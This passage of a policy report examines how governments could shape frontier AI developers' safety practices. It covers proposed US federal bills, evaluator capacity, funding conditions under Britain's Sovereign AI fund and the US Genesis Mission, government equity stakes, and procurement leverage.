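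### The federal bills of December 2026

Three bills before Congress would make such checks compulsory, but none had become law by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

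The bills differ most in who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would both leave testing to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that examine models under government supervision. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

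The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since it began as a June draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft opened with definitions and CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers. The December revision has no formal Republican sponsor.

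Supporters of private verifiers argue that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a press statement from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competing verifiers could offer more expertise and better pay than the civil service. Competition could also make them lenient if developers choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be both faster and more independent than building a new industry to do it.

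Either approach needs public testers who know what a good test looks like. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a proposed requirement for evaluation by CAISI would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI's 2024 allocation was about a ninth of AISI's annual budget, and even AISI does not keep evaluators inside companies or have to finish its work before a launch. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act without much more funding for CAISI, developers would either wait or get a superficial examination.

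The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. No publicly funded programme has had this much leverage over training. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the 13 months OpenAI needed to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

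The administration is meanwhile building a separate system. Trump's June order does not mention CAISI, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). It told other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide which models it should cover. Developers may find it harder to prepare for a secret test, but independent researchers cannot check it and other countries cannot adopt it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will need methods, and much of the available software and guidance comes from AISI and CAISI.

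### Whether companies write their own rules

Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break into other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In a September letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The complaint that companies write their own rules is true of only some decisions.

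| Rules | Who chose the risks | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies, within broad terms agreed with governments | The developer | The developer, with optional outside tests |
| SB 53 | The legislature | The developer | The developer, though the state can fine it |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
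| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The government | The government | Government evaluators |

Under all existing rules, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can change a limit it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Several companies have changed their pledges to pause.

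Companies also try to write the laws. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Companies have also hired experts who worked on policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert report behind SB 53 and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic, and one of Carnegie's advisers is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved, so their moves are not evidence that it was biased, but the companies gained people who know how the state plans to check them.

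Europe's code is the best evidence against the complaint that industry writes its own rules. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and campaigners objected to that access. But the chairs kept control of the text, and the final version included outside evaluation and a risk that OpenAI had just dropped. Meta refused to sign the code, which would be unlikely if the industry had written it.

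Developers will keep some influence over any standard, because a regulator who has never tested a frontier model cannot judge which limits are realistic. Publicly funded testers reduce regulators' dependence on developers. They can tell a legislator that a proposed test is too easy, or that a company's claim about cost is exaggerated, without waiting for a company to volunteer the information. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would also have to defend a specific limit, probably in court, against developers who know far more about their own models.

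## Conditions on public money and the state as a customer

A government can attach conditions to a grant, an award of computing time or a purchase contract without a new law like the SAFE AI Act. But a company that dislikes the conditions can turn down the offer.

### How a condition becomes enforceable

A funder can ask a company to publish its results, let outsiders test a model before release, share data, give the funder equity, or charge public bodies a fair price. The funder seldom needs to own what it pays for. The UK government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note* tells officials that "the right to use IP is often more important than ownership". For example, a hospital with a licence to run a diagnostic model can keep using it even if the developer owns it.

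An enforceable contract states exactly what the company must do, lets the funder check, and includes a penalty. If only money is at stake, a company will accept a condition when:

value of the support > cost of the condition

It will keep its promise when:

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of keeping the promise

Suppose a start-up wins a £2 million contract that requires a £100,000 outside safety test. If the funder audits half its contracts and can withhold a final payment of £500,000, skipping the test would cost the start-up £250,000 on average, so it will probably pay for the test. These sums would be trivial to a frontier developer asked to postpone a launch.

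Funders have the most bargaining power before they pay, and paying in stages lets them keep some of it. After South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver from its model-building contest for reusing part of a Chinese model, the remaining teams had good reason to take the rules seriously. Naver broke a rule about technological independence, but a ministry could enforce a safety rule in the same way.

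### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

Sovereign AI, a £500 million British government programme, announced its first group of companies in April 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*. The programme buys shares in start-ups and offers them computing time, grants and government contracts.

Start-ups could apply for up to 1 million GPU-hours on AIRR, nearly seven times the largest Innovator award. Sovereign AI requires applicants to do substantial AI research in the UK and expects recipients to obey the law, "including UK copyright law", according to its *Procurement* page. Recipients would have to obey the law anyway, but the fund could perhaps act on a breach faster than a court.

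Under the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, the government gives grants for datasets and automated laboratories. It will pay up to 100% of eligible costs if the creator gives up commercial use and offers "broad, open, non-discriminatory access", while a commercial project ordinarily gets up to 50%. The creator of a dataset that costs £4 million to make could therefore get up to £2 million more by making it open. A hospital trust might accept that, but a company that expects to earn £10 million from the dataset would not. The first round had only £9 million to award, although the fund hopes to spend up to £160 million over four years.

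The government launched its procurement competition on 31 August 2026. The four opening challenges cover productivity in the health service, more efficient computing, AI for the armed forces, and the security of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives a range of £250,000 to £10 million per contract, with most expected to be around £1–3 million. The scheme has up to £100 million in total.

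The terms are generous to suppliers. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* promises upfront payments where appropriate and lets companies keep the intellectual property they create. An earlier consultation, copied in *Request for Information* on the tender website Stotles, proposed that the state keep a right to use the results, but added that "Government is not intended to capture any economic value from the IP." This makes sense if the aim is to attract small companies that public buyers usually shut out, but if one of them becomes very valuable, the contract itself will earn the public nothing.

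The competition is open only to start-ups and other small or medium-sized firms, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot bid. The largest contract would also be small for them, worth about three hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The agent security challenge could still affect them indirectly. A start-up that builds a good way to monitor AI agents might sell it to frontier developers, or to customers who then expect developers to support it. Sovereign AI's preference for entries that would help with wide adoption, such as those built on open-source software, should make this easier.

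### The Genesis Mission's contracts

The American government's Genesis Mission has stricter terms. The White House order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the energy secretary to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit" and to set policies on who owns and licenses inventions. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. LawAI, a legal research group, adds that the order cannot provide new funding or legal authority, so any obligation on companies has to come from their contracts.

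In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy published *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which applicants can negotiate. Under the milestone version, the department pays for each piece of work only after accepting it. It reviews the project after six months and can inspect the company's records.

Companies keep the inventions they make with public money, but the government gets a free licence to use them. It also has march-in rights, which let it make a company license an invention to others if, for example, the company fails to put it to use or to meet a health or safety need. American agencies have had these rights since 1980 but did not use them in the first forty years, despite several petitions about drug prices, so companies have little reason to fear them.

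The samples also have the strictest safety terms of any scheme in this section. One version requires a risk plan aligned with NIST's framework, which makes voluntary guidance a contractual duty. Companies and laboratories must describe the known risks of each model they release. Before releasing one that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, "the Parties will conduct red-team testing and a safety assessment". In red-team testing, experts deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm.

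These duties apply to models developed within the project. If OpenAI adapted a model to predict how fuel behaves in a fusion reactor, the duties would cover the adapted version but not the next GPT. The parties would also do the testing themselves. The effect on frontier development would be larger if a company used the same procedure for all its models, but it would not have to.

The samples offer a choice on openness. In one version, participants agree to publish their work, including the model's parameters, under an open-source licence. Another version protects confidential data for a period of years and bars companies from sharing it with foreign-controlled organisations for two years without permission, unless they release it freely to everyone.

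### Shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Donald Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in return for shares.

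A shareholder's influence depends on the rights that come with the shares. The American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By contrast, its single "golden share" in US Steel gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so the government could not use donated ordinary shares to replace the directors. A golden share with a veto over dangerous releases would give the government more influence than a large stake without special rights.

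A stake would also give the government a reason to want quick launches. If a delay cost a company $1 billion in profit, a government that owned half of it would in effect lose $500 million, and households would get smaller dividends. Sanders's plan could therefore give the government more power to stop a release but make it more reluctant to do so.

### Buying from frontier developers

Governments are also customers of frontier developers, though often not very profitable ones. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American agencies their chatbots for a dollar. In Britain, DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) sought help with an AI assistant for the government's website. techUK, describing what appears to be the same project, said the main contract would be unpaid. Companies may accept such terms to gain a prestigious customer and later sales, but a government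 that pays nothing has little to withhold if it wants better safeguards.

The clearest attempt by a state customer to change a frontier developer's rules came in February 2026, when the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude, which would have weakened them. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic could afford to lose its main defence contract, which was worth up to $200 million. This is good evidence that a large public contract cannot buy every concession, and that giving the state more leverage would not always make AI safer.

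### Too little money

The simplest explanation for public programmes' limited leverage is that they are too small. Davies notes in *A Lost Decade?* that Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. DeepMind cited access to computing power as one reason for selling itself to Google in 2014. A state able to offer enough chips might have kept the company independent, or asked for something in return.

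But influence was not always expensive. Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind, less than Sovereign AI's budget today. Britain could have asked for commitments on research or safety before the sale, although it had few legal powers over such takeovers then. AISI, with about £66 million a year, has found faults that frontier developers fixed. Lack of money is a better explanation for why public models and supercomputers trail the frontier than for why governments ask so little of the companies they support.

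### Growth as the aim

Davies offers a different explanation. British governments wanted to do well in an existing race, and judged themselves by start-ups, citations and their place in world rankings. They had no clear idea of what a domestic AI industry was for. Powell and Jung (2026) extend this criticism to the EU in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank. They find that governments have put much more effort into growing AI than into shaping it, and still measure success mainly by investment and the size of the industry.

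The terms of current schemes support this view, because governments attach firm conditions but mostly about where the benefits go. Innovate UK's *Funding competition AI Champions*, part of a "Frontier AI" scheme, requires companies to do the work in Britain and exploit the results "from or in the UK". Under the Genesis samples, a company that breaks the rule on manufacturing in the United States can lose every invention from its project without compensation. The Genesis order calls for annual reports on computing, users, scientific results and partnerships, but not on how companies build or release frontier models.

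The criticism is less fair to AISI and the EU code of practice, which did set out to influence frontier developers. Powell and Jung treat safety as a separate strand of policy, and they accept that Europe has good reasons to speed up. Their remedy mainly concerns how people use AI. IPPR found that 85% of AI applications aimed at general improvements to processes and only 15% at specific problems in particular sectors, so Powell and Jung want governments to buy more AI for purposes such as preventing illness. That could greatly improve public services without changing OpenAI's safeguards.

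### Fragmented delivery

Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, blame years of "policy hyperactivity". They argue that British governments launched ambitious but short-term, fragmented and poorly evaluated plans, then replaced them before dealing with underlying problems such as expensive electricity. Davies cites an IPPR count of 11 growth plans or industrial strategies between 2010 and 2023, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. This turnover gives companies little reason to change long-term plans for a minister who may leave within two years.

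Canada's policy has been much steadier than Britain's. CIFAR has run the chairs programme with the same three institutes since 2017, yet there is little evidence that it changed what frontier developers do. Better delivery would probably have given Britain more computing power and more successful start-ups, but it would not have produced safety conditions, because nobody had planned to impose them.

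### The case against steering

The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi doubt that governments should direct private research at all. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), they argue that officials cannot know which innovations will be valuable, and that free experimentation by companies and customers works better. ARIA's experience supports their first point, since frontier models overtook part of its plan within about a year.

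Conditions can also put companies off. From 1989 the NIH asked companies that did joint research with its laboratories to charge reasonable prices for the resulting products. It dropped the clause in 1995, after its director, Harold Varmus, concluded that the clause had driven companies away. The number of agreements then rose sharply, partly because the NIH had introduced a simpler kind of agreement for exchanging materials. Sovereign AI's light terms reflect a similar worry about putting off start-ups.

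The objection to steering is weaker where a company's product could harm people who never agreed to use it, since customers have little reason to pay to protect those people. Conditions also bind only the companies that choose to take the money. The practical warning is harder to answer, because frontier developers need public money even less than drug companies do. Conditions are more likely to work when a government offers something developers cannot easily buy elsewhere, such as classified knowledge about nuclear weapons.

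### What public programmes owe to companies

The Genesis Mission also depends on the companies it might be used to influence. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing power, access to AI models, expertise and direct funding. A department timeline (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) lists the supercomputer Lux, built with AMD, and two more planned with Oracle and Nvidia. NAIRR relies on similar contributions.

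Officials who will soon need a company's credits have a reason not to insist on a safety test it doesn't want. The early agreements required little. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed memorandums with the US Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a way to "explore opportunities". The start-up Radical AI, which also signed, "went back and forth" over the wording to suit its expertise, according to FedScoop. Such tailoring is normal and may be harmless.

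The department has some protection. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) says products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", which should make it easier to change suppliers. The partners include direct competitors, and the national laboratories have scientific data that companies want. These announcements don't prove that any donor has weakened a public programme's rules. If the department published the signed Genesis contracts, outsiders could compare them with the samples to check whether the safety terms remained after negotiation.
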